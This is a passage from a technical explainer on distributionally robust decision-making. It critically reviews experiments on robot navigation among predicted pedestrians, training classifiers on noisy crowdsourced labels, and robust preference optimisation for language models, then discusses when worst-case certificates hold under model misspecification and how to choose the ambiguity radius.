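The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. If the test contexts followed the same distribution as the training contexts, only about 20 of the 200 were rare, and the paper gives no standard errors. The synthetic comparison also used one fixed radius per method, and the radii are in different units, so some methods may have had a better setting than others. On M5, the radii of the KL, Wasserstein and Sinkhorn sets varied with recent costs, while the training-loss budget stayed fixed, which may partly explain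 why the method with that budget ordered far too much.

### A robot among pedestrians

The other experiment uses SocialGAN, a published model that observes eight frames of pedestrian movement and generates the next twelve. It provides samples but no probabilities. A simulated robot plans twelve moves towards a goal, and the researchers check the plan against the paths the pedestrians actually took. They built 200 tasks from 50 recorded scenes, choosing routes on which the model predicted a 60–90% chance of collision for a robot that went straight ahead.

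| Method | Collisions | Within 0.8 m of a pedestrian | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model alone | 22 | 106 | 200 |
| KL ball | 14 | 90 | 200 |
| Wasserstein ball | 34 | 72 | 142 |
| Generator family with Sinkhorn radius | 11 | 55 | 195 |

The reported 50% reduction is the fall from 22 collisions to 11. Reweighting SocialGAN's own samples with a KL ball achieved most of this reduction, and the remaining difference of three collisions in 200 tasks could easily be chance, especially as four tasks share each scene. The fall in close approaches is more convincing, though achieving it meant that five robots did not reach the goal in time.

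Zhang and colleagues say the Wasserstein ball did badly because it moved pedestrian positions freely, so the robot took distorted routes to avoid paths that people would not walk. This is the best evidence in the paper that the generator family adds something beyond the radius. However, the optimisation also differed, as the Wasserstein method always ran for 180 outer steps, while the generator-based method ran for up to 500 on the riskiest tasks. Both methods represented the worst case with only eight sampled futures.

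The test also leaves out one way the truth could fall outside the set. The pedestrians in the recordings never saw a robot. If they met one on a real pavement, they would step aside, stop or stare, and a generator trained on people walking among people may be unable to produce those paths at any radius.

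## Training classifiers on noisy labels

The shop and the hospital in the earlier examples eventually observe the outcome, but with crowdsourced labels, the true label may never be known. Guo and colleagues designed their version of the conditional objective for this case. Their reference distribution estimates the probability of each possible true label, given a photograph and the annotators' votes.

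### Estimating the true label from votes

The estimate comes from Bayes' theorem. For a photograph x with votes v,

$$\hat P(Y=j\,|\,x,v)\ \propto\ \hat P(Y=j\,|\,x)\ \hat P(v\,|\,Y=j).$$

The first factor is what a classifier predicts from the photograph alone. The second depends on how often annotators confuse one label with another. The left-hand side is called the posterior.

Suppose a photograph is equally likely to show a dog or a wolf. Three annotators, each right 80% of the time, vote dog, dog and wolf. If they make errors independently, these votes have probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128 if the photograph shows a dog and 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032 if it shows a wolf, so the posterior probability of a dog is 0.8. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) treats vote-combining methods as ways to estimate this posterior. Majority voting can be treated this way too, with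 the share of votes for a dog as the estimate, which here is 2/3.

The first two annotators might always make the same mistakes, perhaps because both take snow in the background as a sign of a wolf. Their two votes would then provide only as much evidence as one, and the correct posterior would be 0.5. Collecting more photographs would not correct a model that treats these annotators as independent. The confusion rates can also vary between photographs, and the classifier's own predictions may be wrong because large networks memorise incorrect labels.

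To estimate the confusion rates, Guo and colleagues first train a classifier on the majority labels, usually for 20 or 30 passes through the data, and keep the images with the smallest losses. The share they keep is one minus the estimated error rate. They then treat the majority labels of these images as correct and count how often each combination of votes occurs with each label. This probably understates the confusion rates, because images with small losses tend to be easy ones. With a single vote per image, the majority label is the vote itself and the count would show no errors, so the single-vote experiments presumably use another substitute for the true label. Guo and colleagues do not aim for a precise posterior, and their method can use other estimates.

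### The robust prediction for one image

Let q be the posterior probability of a dog and t the probability that the classifier predicts. Changing one label to another has a transport cost of κ, so in a Wasserstein ball of order p and radius ε, at most

$$\rho=\frac{\varepsilon^p}{\kappa^p}$$

of the probability can change labels. With p = 1 and κ = 1, this scaled radius ρ is the total variation radius.

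The experiments use log loss, with probabilities clipped to between 0.01 and 0.99 to keep the loss finite. Suppose t is at least 1/2. The loss is then higher if the animal is a wolf, so the worst case moves ρ from dog to wolf, and the expected loss becomes

$$-(q-\rho)\log t-(1-q+\rho)\log(1-t).$$

This is the ordinary expected log loss with q − ρ in place of q, so it is smallest at t = q − ρ, provided this is at least 1/2. By the same argument, the best prediction when a wolf is more likely is q + ρ, provided this is at most 1/2. If q is within ρ of 1/2, the best prediction is 1/2. The robust prediction is therefore the posterior moved towards 1/2 by the scaled radius, stopping at 1/2.

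For the photograph above, a radius of 0.1 changes the prediction from 0.8 to 0.7. This lowers the worst-case risk from 0.639 to 0.611, but raises the expected loss from 0.500 to 0.526 if the posterior of 0.8 was right.

Another loss gives a more abrupt answer. With linear loss, the loss is the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong label. For t of at least 1/2, the worst-case risk is

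$$(q-\rho)(1-t)+(1-q+\rho)t,$$

which is a straight line in t. It falls as t rises if q − ρ is above 1/2, so the best prediction is then 1. Otherwise the best prediction is 1/2, which amounts to giving no label. At a radius of 0.1, the classifier labels the photograph a dog only if the posterior is above 0.6.

### Pseudo-labels from a likelihood ratio

The training algorithm uses this threshold to filter images. A posterior of at least 0.6 means a dog is at least 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely as a wolf. With more than two classes, the algorithm compares the two most likely labels. If the ratio of their probabilities is at least a constant C, the algorithm gives the image the more likely label as a pseudo-label, which training then treats as correct. Otherwise, the algorithm leaves the image out for that pass.

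This rule does not follow exactly from the theory when there are more than two classes. For linear loss, the paper proves that the best prediction divides its probability equally among the k most likely labels, for some k. If the posterior is 0.45 for a dog, 0.40 for a wolf and 0.15 for a fox, and the radius ρ is 0.1, the best prediction assigns 1/2 each to dog and wolf. Dog gets all the probability only if its posterior probability exceeds both the second-highest probability and 1/K by at least ρ, where K is the number of classes. The algorithm instead requires the ratio of the probabilities, rather than their difference, to be large enough.

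Pseudo-labels also change the centre of the ambiguity set. With C = 1.5, training treats a photograph with a posterior of 0.8 as a dog with probability 1. A ball of radius 0.1 around 1 contains only probabilities of at least 0.9, so it excludes the original posterior. The robust prediction for this image alone is then 0.9 instead of 0.7. The algorithm is therefore less cautious than the theorem about the images it keeps, although it is more cautious about doubtful images, which it leaves out.

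### The closed-form risk and the multiplier

Training uses the average radius and its single multiplier, as described earlier. For each image and each label it might have, let α be the increase in loss if that label changed to the one the classifier considers least likely. Sort these increases from largest to smallest, and let P⁽ᵏ⁾ be the reference probability that goes with the k-th. The worst-case risk is

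$$\overline{\mathcal R}_\varepsilon=\mathcal R_0+\frac1n\sum_{k<s}P^{(k)}\alpha^{(k)}+O\Big(\frac1n\Big)\alpha^{(s)},$$

where 𝓡₀ is the ordinary average loss and s is the position at which the radius runs out. The best multiplier is α⁽ˢ⁾/κᵖ.

With 20 pseudo-labelled images and two classes, a scaled radius of 0.1 allows two labels to change. In the worst case, these are the labels of the images on which the classifier is most confident. If the classifier gives their pseudo-labels probabilities of 0.99 and 0.95, the changes increase their losses by log 99 = 4.60 and log 19 = 2.94. This adds 7.54/20 = 0.38 to the risk, and the multiplier is 2.94 (with κ = 1). Training thus penalises the most confident predictions, although these are not necessarily the ones with the wrong labels.

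An exact multiplier for every small change to the network would require repeated sorting. Guo and colleagues instead take one step per pass through the data, starting from the closed-form value λ₀:

$$\lambda=\lambda_0+a\,(B-\varepsilon^p).$$

Here B is the average transport cost of the label changes in the current worst case, and a is a positive step size. If B exceeds the limit set by the radius, the multiplier rises, which penalises label changes more heavily.

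### Two networks that teach each other

The full algorithm trains two networks in parallel:

1. Train both on the majority labels, and estimate the confusion rates.
2. Compute a posterior for every image from each network's predictions and the confusion rates.
3. Assign pseudo-labels to the images whose likelihood ratio is at least C.
4. Train each network on the pseudo-labels from the other network, using the robust loss with the current multiplier.
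5. Update the multipliers and return to step 2.

A network trained on its own pseudo-labels tends to reinforce its mistakes. Having the two networks exchange pseudo-labels reduces this risk as long as they make different mistakes.

### What the generalisation bound compares

Let π̂ be the classifier that minimises the worst-case risk on n images. With probability at least 1 − η,

$$\overline{\mathcal R}_\varepsilon(\hat\pi)\le\inf_{\pi\in\Pi}\overline{\mathcal R}_\varepsilon(\pi)+\frac{C_2}{\sqrt n}\Big(\frac{L\kappa^p}{\varepsilon^{p-1}}+L'J\Big)+2M\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\eta)}{2n}}.$$

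L and L′ bound how fast the loss changes with the label and the prediction, respectively, M is the largest possible loss, and J measures the complexity of the class of classifiers.

The bound compares the worst-case error of the learned classifier with that of the best classifier in its class. Both worst cases are taken over the same ambiguity set around the estimated posterior. Neither error is measured on the true labels, so the bound limits the learned classifier's error on those labels only if the ambiguity set contains their distribution.

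The bound is also too loose to use here. With the constants from the proof, 45,000 images and the clipped log loss, the complexity term is about 43J. J is above 0.4 for any class containing two classifiers that completely disagree about some image, so this term exceeds 17, while the largest possible loss is 4.6. The bound also assumes that the posterior is fixed in advance, but the algorithm recomputes it from the training data on every pass.

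### Results with simulated annotators

The main experiments use CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes respectively. Each has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, and the researchers set aside a tenth of the training images for choosing between models. Five simulated annotators labelled the training images, with errors that depended on the image, and the researchers kept one randomly chosen label per image. "Majority vote" in the table therefore means ordinary training on that label. The table shows the percentage of test images classified correctly, averaged over five runs.

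| Dataset and label error | Majority vote | Best baseline | Robust method | Clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, about 20% | 80.9 | 85.4 | 88.1 | 88.6 |
| CIFAR-10, about 35% | 76.1 | 82.0 | 87.4 | 88.6 |
| CIFAR-10, about 50% | 69.7 | 81.3 | 86.6 | 88.6 |
| CIFAR-100, about 20% | 51.0 | 58.7 | 60.2 | 58.8 |
| CIFAR-100, about 35% | 44.8 | 53.1 | 56.7 | 58.8 |
| CIFAR-100, about 50% | 38.5 | 49.0 | 54.2 | 58.8 |

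The best baseline is LogitClip, CoDis or Co-teaching, depending on the row. LogitClip limits the size of a network's raw outputs. CoDis and Co-teaching each train a pair of networks and select images that probably have correct labels.

On CIFAR-10, the robust method loses only two points of accuracy relative to training on clean labels when half the votes are wrong. On CIFAR-100 with 20% error, it beats training on clean labels. Correcting label errors cannot fully explain this result, so part of the method's advantage must come from something else, such as the second network or the penalty on confident predictions, which might also have helped a network trained on clean labels. The clean-label and majority-vote figures come from an earlier paper by the same researchers.

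When annotators are fairly accurate, more votes per image narrow the gap between the robust method and majority voting. In a CIFAR-10 test with 30 annotators and nine votes per image, the robust method scored 89.2% at the low error rate, against 88.3% for majority voting. At the high error rate, the robust method scored 88.8% and majority voting scored 80.9%.

### Results with human annotators

People labelled the images in four other datasets. CIFAR-10N has three votes per image, and about 9% of its majority labels are wrong. CIFAR-100N has one vote per image, and 40% of its labels are wrong. LabelMe has about 2.5 votes per image from a pool of 59 annotators. Animal-10N contains images of five pairs of similar-looking animals, and about 8% of its labels are wrong.

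| Dataset | Majority vote | Best baseline | Robust method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N | 82.8 | 87.2 | 88.3 |
| CIFAR-100N | 46.3 | 52.7 | 53.4 |
| LabelMe | 79.5 | 83.3 | 83.4 |
| Animal-10N | 79.9 | 82.0 | 83.1 |

The robust method comes first every time, but by much less than with simulated annotators. On LabelMe, it leads by about one test image out of 1,188. Its other leads are between 0.8 and 1.1 points and are within two standard errors of zero.

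Guo and colleagues come closest to testing the ambiguity set itself when they vary its radius. They report that accuracy is relatively low when the radius is near zero and falls once the radius becomes too large. This suggests that the set contributes to accuracy, but no experiment removes the second network or the likelihood-ratio filter separately.

They also tried replacing their simple estimate of the confusion rates with each of four more advanced ones. On CIFAR-100N, these combinations scored between 51.1% and 53.1%. Each did better than the advanced method alone, but none matched the 53.4% achieved with the simple estimate.

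### When the chosen label stays the same

The robust prediction for a single image moves towards 1/2 but never crosses it. If all mistakes are equally bad, predictions of 0.7 and 0.8 give the same label. With several classes and total variation distance, the worst-case probability of error for label j is 1 − max(Pⱼ − ρ, 0), so the most likely label is still a best choice at any radius ρ.

Unequal costs change this. Suppose a clinic must decide whether to call a patient back after a scan. An unnecessary call costs 1 and a missed illness costs 5. If q is the estimated probability of illness, the clinic should call when 5q is greater than 1 − q, which means when q is above 1/6, or 0.167. With a total variation radius ρ, it compares the worst-case cost of each action and calls if

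$$5(q+\rho)>1-q+\rho,\qquad\text{or}\qquad q>\frac{1-4\rho}{6}.$$

At a radius of 0.1, the threshold falls to 0.1. A patient with an estimated probability of 0.12 now gets a call. (For larger radii, the cost of calling reaches its maximum of 1 and the formula changes. Above 0.2, the clinic calls everyone.)

The chosen label can also change if some labels are closer together than others. Suppose the posterior is 0.40 for dog, 0.35 for cat and 0.25 for wolf. Dog and wolf are half a unit apart, and the other pairs are one unit apart. With a Wasserstein radius of 0.1, the probability of dog can fall to 0.20, but that of cat can fall only to 0.25, so the robust choice is cat.

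Neither exception explains the higher accuracy in the experiments, where all errors count equally and all labels are equally far apart. The improvement must come from training a network that uses the same parameters for all images. For example, suppose the network cannot distinguish three photographs whose posterior probabilities of showing a dog are 0.55, 0.55 and 0.30. Choosing the most likely label for each gives two dogs and a wolf, so the network learns to predict dog. A filter with C = 1.5 drops the first two photographs, so the network learns to predict wolf. Wolf is the better prediction if the posteriors are correct, because the average probability of a dog is 0.47.

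### The same question for joint sets

For joint sets, worst-case training has even less effect on the chosen labels. In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) consider sets that limit an f-divergence over the joint distribution of covariates and labels. They prove that, of two classifiers, the one with the lower ordinary error rate also has the lower worst-case error rate, as long as the worst-case rates are below 1. The loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer, so the worst-case error rate depends only on the ordinary error rate and rises with it.

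This holds even for restricted classifiers, which is not true with a per-context radius. Suppose a classifier must give the same label to two kinds of photograph. The first kind makes up 30% of cases and always shows a dog. The second shows a wolf with probability 0.7 and a dog otherwise. Always answering dog has an error rate of 49%, and always answering wolf has one of 51%. With a total variation radius of 0.1 in each context, the worst-case rates are 59% for dog and 58% for wolf, so wolf becomes the better answer. The rate for wolf rises less because that answer is already always wrong for the first kind. In a joint set of the same radius, the rates are 59% for dog and 61% for wolf, so dog remains better.

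In practice, networks train on a smooth substitute for the error rate, such as log loss. Hu and colleagues show that with unlimited data and no restrictions on the classifier, the common substitutes still lead to the best labels for the training distribution. With limited data and two classes, worst-case training gives a solution that ordinary training could also reach with a steeper loss, which is more sensitive to outliers. They attribute these results to the error rate being insensitive and the joint set being too flexible, and propose adding assumptions about the structure of the shift.

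This sensitivity tends to give wrong labels extra weight, as with the mistyped hospital stay. But under Guo and colleagues' set, with two classes and the same radius for each image, the robust loss for a pseudo-label is the ordinary log loss while t is below 1/2. Above 1/2, the loss is smallest at t = 1 − ρ. An image that contradicts its pseudo-label therefore gets no extra weight, and fitting any pseudo-label with near certainty has no benefit.

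### Disagreement between annotators as a radius

One way to avoid choosing a radius is to build the set from the annotators. In *Structured Credal Learning*, Venkatesh, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2026) treat each annotator as a conditional distribution of labels and allow every mixture of these distributions. If the covariate distribution is fixed and each annotator always gives the same item the same label, the size of the set (the largest total variation distance between two of its members) equals the highest rate of disagreement between any two annotators. As with mixtures of several sources, the worst case for any given classifier is a single component, here one annotator's distribution.

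The disagreement rate depends on how common each kind of item is. Suppose two radiologists disagree on 2% of clear scans and 40% of blurred ones. If a tenth of scans are blurred, they disagree on 5.8% overall. At a hospital where half are blurred, they disagree on 21%, although neither has changed how they read a scan. Venkatesh and colleagues call this a gating effect. The method also misses mistakes that both radiologists make, because they do not disagree on those scans.

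### Noisy human preferences

Developers of language models use similar data when they train on human preferences. In direct preference optimisation, each record contains a prompt, two responses and a label for the one a person preferred. The model assigns the preferred response a probability of

$$\frac1{1+e^{-m}},$$

where the margin m measures how far training has raised the probability of that response relative to the other. The loss is the log loss of this probability, so this is the dog-or-wolf problem with the prompt and both responses as the context.

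*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) puts its ambiguity set on the preference probability alone and treats the prompts and responses as reliable, on the grounds that more data reduces uncertainty about them but is unlikely to remove the noise in human preferences. *TPO* (2026) also varies the prompts and the weights of different groups of people, but one of its three levels changes only the label for a given prompt and pair. At that level, the loss has a closed form, and the best margin shrinks as the radius grows. With a total variation radius of 0.1, for example, a preference probability of 0.8 would become 0.7, and the best margin would fall from log 4 = 1.39 to log(7/3) = 0.85.

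The preferred response stays the same, as it would in the image problem. But the smaller margin determines how strongly the language model favours that response when it generates text, so a robust method can change the model's behaviour without reversing any preference.

*Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the approach from pairs to rankings of several responses. Its ambiguity set contains alternative distributions of the ranking for a given prompt and list, and its robust loss splits exactly into the ordinary loss and a worst-case loss. In offline experiments, the method helped most when the rankings contained systematic errors, especially severe errors about which response came first.

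## What the guarantees say under misspecification

A certificate is an upper bound on the true expected loss, and the argument for it rests on three premises:

1. In almost every context, the ambiguity set contains the true conditional distribution, P\*(Y|X=x).
2. Contexts occur at the frequencies P(X) used in the objective.
3. The computed worst case is at least as high as the real worst case over the set.

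If the first premise holds, P\* is one of the distributions in the supremum, so for any decision rule π

$$\mathbb E_{Y\sim P^*(\cdot|x)}\,\ell(\pi(x),Y)\ \le\ \sup_{Q\in\mathcal A_r(x)}\mathbb E_{Y\sim Q}\,\ell(\pi(x),Y)$$

in almost every context. Averaging both sides over P(X) gives 𝓡\*(π) ≤ 𝓡ᵣ(π), where 𝓡\* is the true expected loss. With an average radius, it is enough for the distance between the learned and true distributions to be at most r on average.

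The inequality holds for every rule at once, including one chosen because its estimated loss looked low. The optimiser's curse, which made the ice cream shop too optimistic after ten rainy days, so cannot invalidate the certificate. The first premise is the hardest to justify, because nobody observes a conditional distribution. If the second fails, the bound for each context still holds and only the average is wrong. The third can fail when an algorithm stops at a local maximum, as the search for the worst generator may.

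### How far the robust decision can be from the best one

A valid upper bound may still belong to a poor decision. Suppose the set is a Wasserstein ball of order 1 in each context, and the loss changes by at most L when the outcome changes by one unit. Let π\* be the rule with the lowest true expected loss and π̂ᵣ the robust rule. Then

$$\mathcal R^*(\hat\pi_r)\ \le\ \mathcal R_r(\hat\pi_r)\ \le\ \mathcal R_r(\pi^*)\ \le\ \mathcal R^*(\pi^*)+2Lr.$$

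By the certificate, the expected loss of the robust rule π̂ᵣ is at most its worst-case risk over the ball. Because π̂ᵣ minimises the worst-case risk, this is no greater than the worst-case risk of the rule with the lowest expected loss. The true distribution and every distribution in the ball are within r of the learned distribution, so by the triangle inequality every distribution in the ball is within 2r of the true one. The best rule's worst-case risk therefore exceeds its expected loss by at most 2Lr, which means the robust rule's excess risk, its expected loss above the best achievable, is also at most 2Lr.

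The ordinary rule π̂₀, which minimises the expected loss 𝓡₀ under the learned distribution, has the same guarantee:

$$\mathcal R^*(\hat\pi_0)\ \le\ \mathcal R_0(\hat\pi_0)+Lr\ \le\ \mathcal R_0(\pi^*)+Lr\ \le\ \mathcal R^*(\pi^*)+2Lr.$$

This generic bound gives no reason to prefer the robust rule. A difference appears only when some decisions are more sensitive to the outcome than others. Write L(π) for the sensitivity of a particular rule and D for the actual distance between the learned and true distributions, taken to be the same in every context. The same steps give

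$$\text{robust: } L(\pi^*)\,(r+D),\qquad \text{ordinary: } \big(L(\hat\pi_0)+L(\pi^*)\big)\,D.$$

The robust bound is lower when L(π\*)r is less than L(π̂₀)D. This comparison favours the robust rule if the best decision π\* is insensitive to error, the ordinary decision π̂₀ is sensitive to it, and the radius r is not much larger than the actual error D.

Suppose the delivery firm can now buy a guaranteed service for B parcels at £4 each. Its model gives a 0.3 probability of late delivery, so ordinary delivery has an expected cost of £3 and looks cheaper. With a total variation radius of 0.3, the worst-case expected cost of ordinary delivery is £6, so the robust firm buys the guarantee. If the true probability is 0.6, this saves an average of £2 a parcel. The robust bound on excess risk is zero, because the guarantee is the best decision and its cost does not depend on the outcome, while the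 ordinary bound is £10 × 0.3 = £3. If the model is right, ordinary delivery is the best decision, and its cost does depend on the outcome. The ordinary bound is then zero, the robust bound is £3, and the firm wastes an average of £1 a parcel on the guarantee.

For the ice cream shop with unlimited demand, every order has a sensitivity of £3 per crate, so the two bounds are equal when r = D.

### A parametric reference distribution

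*Hedging Complexity in Generalization via a Parametric Distributionally Robust Optimization Framework* (Iyengar, Lam and Wang, 2022) develops this comparison for reference distributions from a parametric family, such as normal distributions or a generative neural network. The paper first proves it without covariates, then extends it to include them. With high probability, the robust decision's excess risk is at most twice the radius times the sensitivity of the best decision. The bound for the ordinary decision has the same form but uses the largest sensitivity of any permitted decision, since the ordinary method might choose that one.

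For the KL divergence, the robust bound is proportional to the square root of the radius and to the largest loss the best decision can incur. Dividing the radius by 100 therefore divides the bound by only 10.

Using a parametric family avoids the slow rate of n to the power −1/D for a Wasserstein ball around the raw data, where D is the number of components of the outcome. With ten components and 1,000 records, that rate gives a radius of about 0.5, ignoring constants. If the family consists of normal distributions with a known covariance and unit variances, the sampling error is of order √(10/1000) = 0.1. But the radius must then also cover the distance between the true distribution and the nearest member of the family.

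The parametric approach works best with moderate samples, a simple outcome distribution and a complicated decision problem. With enough data, a non-parametric method performs better, and Iyengar and colleagues suggest using cross-validation to choose between them. The parametric approach also shifts some of the difficulty to computation, because solving the robust problem requires simulated outcomes from the fitted family. For Wasserstein sets with radius r and D components, one of their bounds requires on the order of (2/r)^D simulations, or about ten trillion when r is 0.1 and D is 10. A second bound avoids the exponential growth but depends on the complexity of the decisions.

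These results compare upper bounds, so a smaller upper bound for the robust method does not prove that its decision is better in a particular problem. For example, it may not be better for the firm with the accurate model.

### Error that more data does not remove

The radius has to cover up to three errors. Let P† be the distribution that the fitted model approaches as the records accumulate. If the new setting differs from the training data, the triangle inequality gives

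$$W_1(P_{\text{new}},\hat P)\ \le\ \underbrace{W_1(P_{\text{new}},P_{\text{train}})}_{\text{concept shift}}+\underbrace{W_1(P_{\text{train}},P^\dagger)}_{\text{model bias}}+\underbrace{W_1(P^\dagger,\hat P)}_{\text{sampling error}}$$

in each context. Only the last term shrinks as the training data grow. Iyengar and colleagues extend their bounds to concept shift by adding its size to the radius, but this requires knowing an upper bound on the shift.

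Suppose the shop's best-fitting straight line predicts demand of 80 crates at 35 degrees, but demand at that temperature is always 60 because people stay indoors. Ignoring noise and sampling error, the prediction has a bias of 20 crates, so any Wasserstein ball around it that contains the truth has a radius of at least 20. With a radius of 20 and no upper limit on demand, the robust order is 80 and its worst-case risk is £60. The certificate is valid, since the shop loses only £20 on the 20 crates left over. But an order of 60 would have cost nothing, and the ambiguity set has not moved the order towards 60.

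Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu (2026), in *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, state the general limit. If a refitted model stays a distance Δ from the truth, the radius of a valid ball cannot fall below Δ, and their bound on the gap between the certificate and the best achievable loss cannot fall below 2LΔ. For the shop, 2LΔ is 2 × £3 × 20 = £120, twice the actual gap of £60. They note that the limit applies to the bound, and that the bias's effect on a particular decision depends on the loss.

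A radius that shrinks as the sample grows makes the effects of misspecification worse. Kuhn and colleagues describe the usual ideal, in which the reference distribution converges to the true distribution, the radius goes to zero, and the robust problem becomes the ordinary problem under the true distribution. Under misspecification, the reference converges to a different distribution, and according to *Residuals-based distributionally robust optimization with covariate information*, the decisions normally approach those that are optimal for the best-fitting but wrong model.

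Suppose the shop sets its radius at 100/√n crates after n days. After day 25, the radius is below 20 and the ball no longer contains the true distribution at 35 degrees. The worst-case risk of ordering 80 crates, at £3 per crate of radius, stays above the true loss of £20 until day 225. After that the certificate is false, and each further day of records moves it further below the true loss. Containment is therefore sufficient but not necessary for a valid certificate, and a certificate can hold for a long time by luck.

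### Every context or the average context

A radius that covers the error in every context may be far larger than necessary for most contexts. Iyengar and colleagues illustrate this with a linear regression that predicts the mean of a normal distribution. The sampling error at x grows with the length of the covariate vector, measured relative to its usual spread. For a typical context, this length is about the square root of the number of covariates, or about 10 with 100 covariates. If the covariates are normally distributed, this length has no upper bound, so the formula gives no finite radius that covers every context.

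Extra covariates increase the error of non-parametric estimates more than that of a regression of fixed form. Iyengar and colleagues report that the non-parametric error shrinks no faster than n^(−1/D) or n^(−1/(D+d)), depending on the method, where n is the sample size, D is the number of outcomes and d is the number of covariates. With one outcome and 20 covariates, halving the error at the second rate takes about two million times as much data, compared with four times for the regression. The regression converges faster, but it is biased when its form is wrong.

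They therefore also prove a bound on excess risk averaged over contexts and datasets. The radius then only has to cover the sampling error on average, so a few unusual contexts no longer determine it. But their condition still uses the largest model bias over all contexts. A model that is accurate on mild days and off by 20 crates at 35 degrees needs a radius of at least 20 everywhere.

A simpler calculation shows what happens if the radius is too small in some contexts. Let D(x) now be the distance between the learned and true distributions at x. If D(x) exceeds r, mixing the two in the right proportions gives a distribution that lies in the ball and is within D(x) − r of the truth. The loss can differ by at most L per unit of this remaining distance, so

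$$\mathcal R^*(\pi)\ \le\ \mathcal R_r(\pi)+L\,\mathbb E_X\big[(D(X)-r)_+\big].$$

The certificate's possible error therefore grows gradually as the true distribution moves further outside the ball. In August, for example, the truth lies 0.3 outside a ball of total variation radius 0.1 around the shop's model for rain. An order of 20 loses £120 more when demand is high than when it is low, so the £36 bound can be too low by at most 0.3 × £120 = £36. The actual loss is £72, so the error equals this maximum.

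If the true conditional distribution lies 0.3 outside the ambiguity ball in a context that occurs on 1% of days, the average correction for that order is only 36p, but the customer or patient in that context faces the whole error.

### Why a guarantee for one context needs an assumption

Ideally, a guarantee would hold in each context without any assumption about the model. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, start from the known result that an exact guarantee of this kind is impossible for prediction sets, which are sets of outcomes meant to contain the actual outcome with a chosen probability. According to *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025), a method that achieves this probability in every context and for every possible distribution must return a trivial set when the covariates are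 continuous.

Suppose a method uses 1,000 past days of the shop's records to produce a set of demands for a forecast of 22.31 degrees, and the set contains the actual demand with probability 0.9 whatever the true distribution is. Now suppose the distribution changes only in a band of temperatures around 22.31 so narrow that one day in a million falls inside it, and demand there is always 8,000 crates. The method must then include 8,000 in its set with probability at least 0.9. But 99.9% of the time the records contain no day from the band, so the method receives the same data as before the change. It must therefore have included 8,000 with probability of about 0.9 before the change too, and the same is true of any other number.

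The same argument applies to ambiguity sets. If an ambiguity set contains the true conditional distribution at 22.31 degrees with probability 0.9, without assumptions, it must contain almost any given distribution with probability close to 0.9. The certificate would then usually be close to the largest possible loss. Every useful certificate for a single context depends on an assumption that connects that context with others, such as a regression of the right form or a limit on how fast P(Y|X) changes with x.

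Estimating only a summary of the conditional distribution, such as its median, is not much easier than estimating the whole distribution. *Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference* (2021) shows that, without assumptions about the distribution, estimating the median outcome given the covariates is as hard as predicting the outcome itself. For example, even with many years of records, an interval for median demand would have to be about as wide as an interval for one day's demand.

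Guarantees that hold on average over contexts don't require such assumptions. Conformal prediction, for instance, sets aside some records, measures how far their outcomes fall from the predictions, and uses a quantile of those errors as the margin for new cases. If new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones, the resulting sets contain the outcome at the chosen rate on average. Barber and colleagues look for guarantees stronger than this average but weaker than exact coverage in every context, which is impossible without further assumptions.

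### Estimating the worst case is a different problem

Many theorems about robust methods bound a quantity other than the true risk. Write π̂ for the rule that a method learns from data. Its true risk exceeds the lowest worst-case risk in its class by

$$\underbrace{\big[\mathcal R^*(\hat\pi)-\mathcal R_r(\hat\pi)\big]}_{\text{at most zero if the set contains the truth}}+\underbrace{\big[\mathcal R_r(\hat\pi)-\inf_\pi\mathcal R_r(\pi)\big]}_{\text{estimation and optimisation error}}.$$

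Statistical learning theory bounds the second bracket, which becomes small with enough data and a good algorithm even if the ambiguity set is built around a useless model. The noisy-label bound and the regret bound for learned policies both apply to this bracket.

The first bracket depends on whether the model's error is within the radius. At 35 degrees, the shop can solve its robust problem exactly, making the second bracket zero, and still have a false certificate.

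### Choosing the radius

A radius based on theory gives a certificate that holds with a stated probability, provided that the assumptions hold and the constants are known. This radius is often large. For outcomes confined to an interval, the Wasserstein distance is at most the length of the interval times the largest gap between the two cumulative distribution functions. Suppose demand lies between 0 and 100 crates and the shop has 200 past days with nearly the same forecast. By a standard inequality, the largest gap between the observed and true cumulative distributions is at most 0.096 with 95% confidence, so the radius is 9.6 crates. At £3 a crate, this adds at most £29 to the worst-case risk. The calculation assumes that all 200 days share tomorrow's conditional distribution. Including a wider range of temperatures would provide more days but require an additional allowance, based on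 a known limit to how fast the distribution changes with temperature.

Cross-validation needs no such constants. It usually tries several radii and keeps the one whose decisions have the lowest average cost on held-out records, but that radius may be well below the model's error. *Residuals-based distributionally robust optimization with covariate information* notes that no held-out sample comes from P(Y|X=x) for the particular x, so standard ways of setting the radius may not find the best one. In the 35-degree example, changing the radius does not change the order, so cross-validation gives no basis for choosing a radius of 20 crates over a radius of zero.

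A third option is to tune the radius until the certificates hold often enough. In a simulation, Zhou and colleagues divide 500 validation outcomes into 50 batches of ten. For each candidate radius, they compute the robust decision and its worst-case risk, then count the batches whose average loss stays below that risk. They keep the smallest radius for which at least 90% of batches do. This procedure tests the certificate for the chosen decision, which is what a user cares about, but it does not show that the set contains the true distribution, so the loss from another decision could still exceed its certificate.

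The result also depends on batch size. The average of ten losses is noisy and often exceeds the expected loss, so even a perfect model usually needs a positive radius to reach 90%. Averages over batches of a hundred would vary less and give a smaller radius for the same model.

In an application to power cuts, Zhou and colleagues adjust the radius every month based on the share of certificates that held over the previous twelve months. The multiplier applied to a baseline radius rises by 1 if only 80% held and falls by about 0.11 if all did. The rule reacts faster to failures than to excess caution, but only after the losses have occurred.

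They also propose a bootstrap radius, set by refitting a diagnostic curve on resampled records and measuring how much it moves. This captures sampling error but not bias that is present in every resample. They add a rough allowance for smoothing bias, found by halving the estimator's bandwidth, and describe the result as a practical proxy without a general guarantee.

### Correcting the set with diagnostic transport

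The diagnostic curve is part of a method that Zhou and colleagues call diagnostic transport. It addresses the bias directly by using held-out outcomes to correct the reference distribution and the distance around it. The original model stays fixed, which helps if a firm cannot retrain it.

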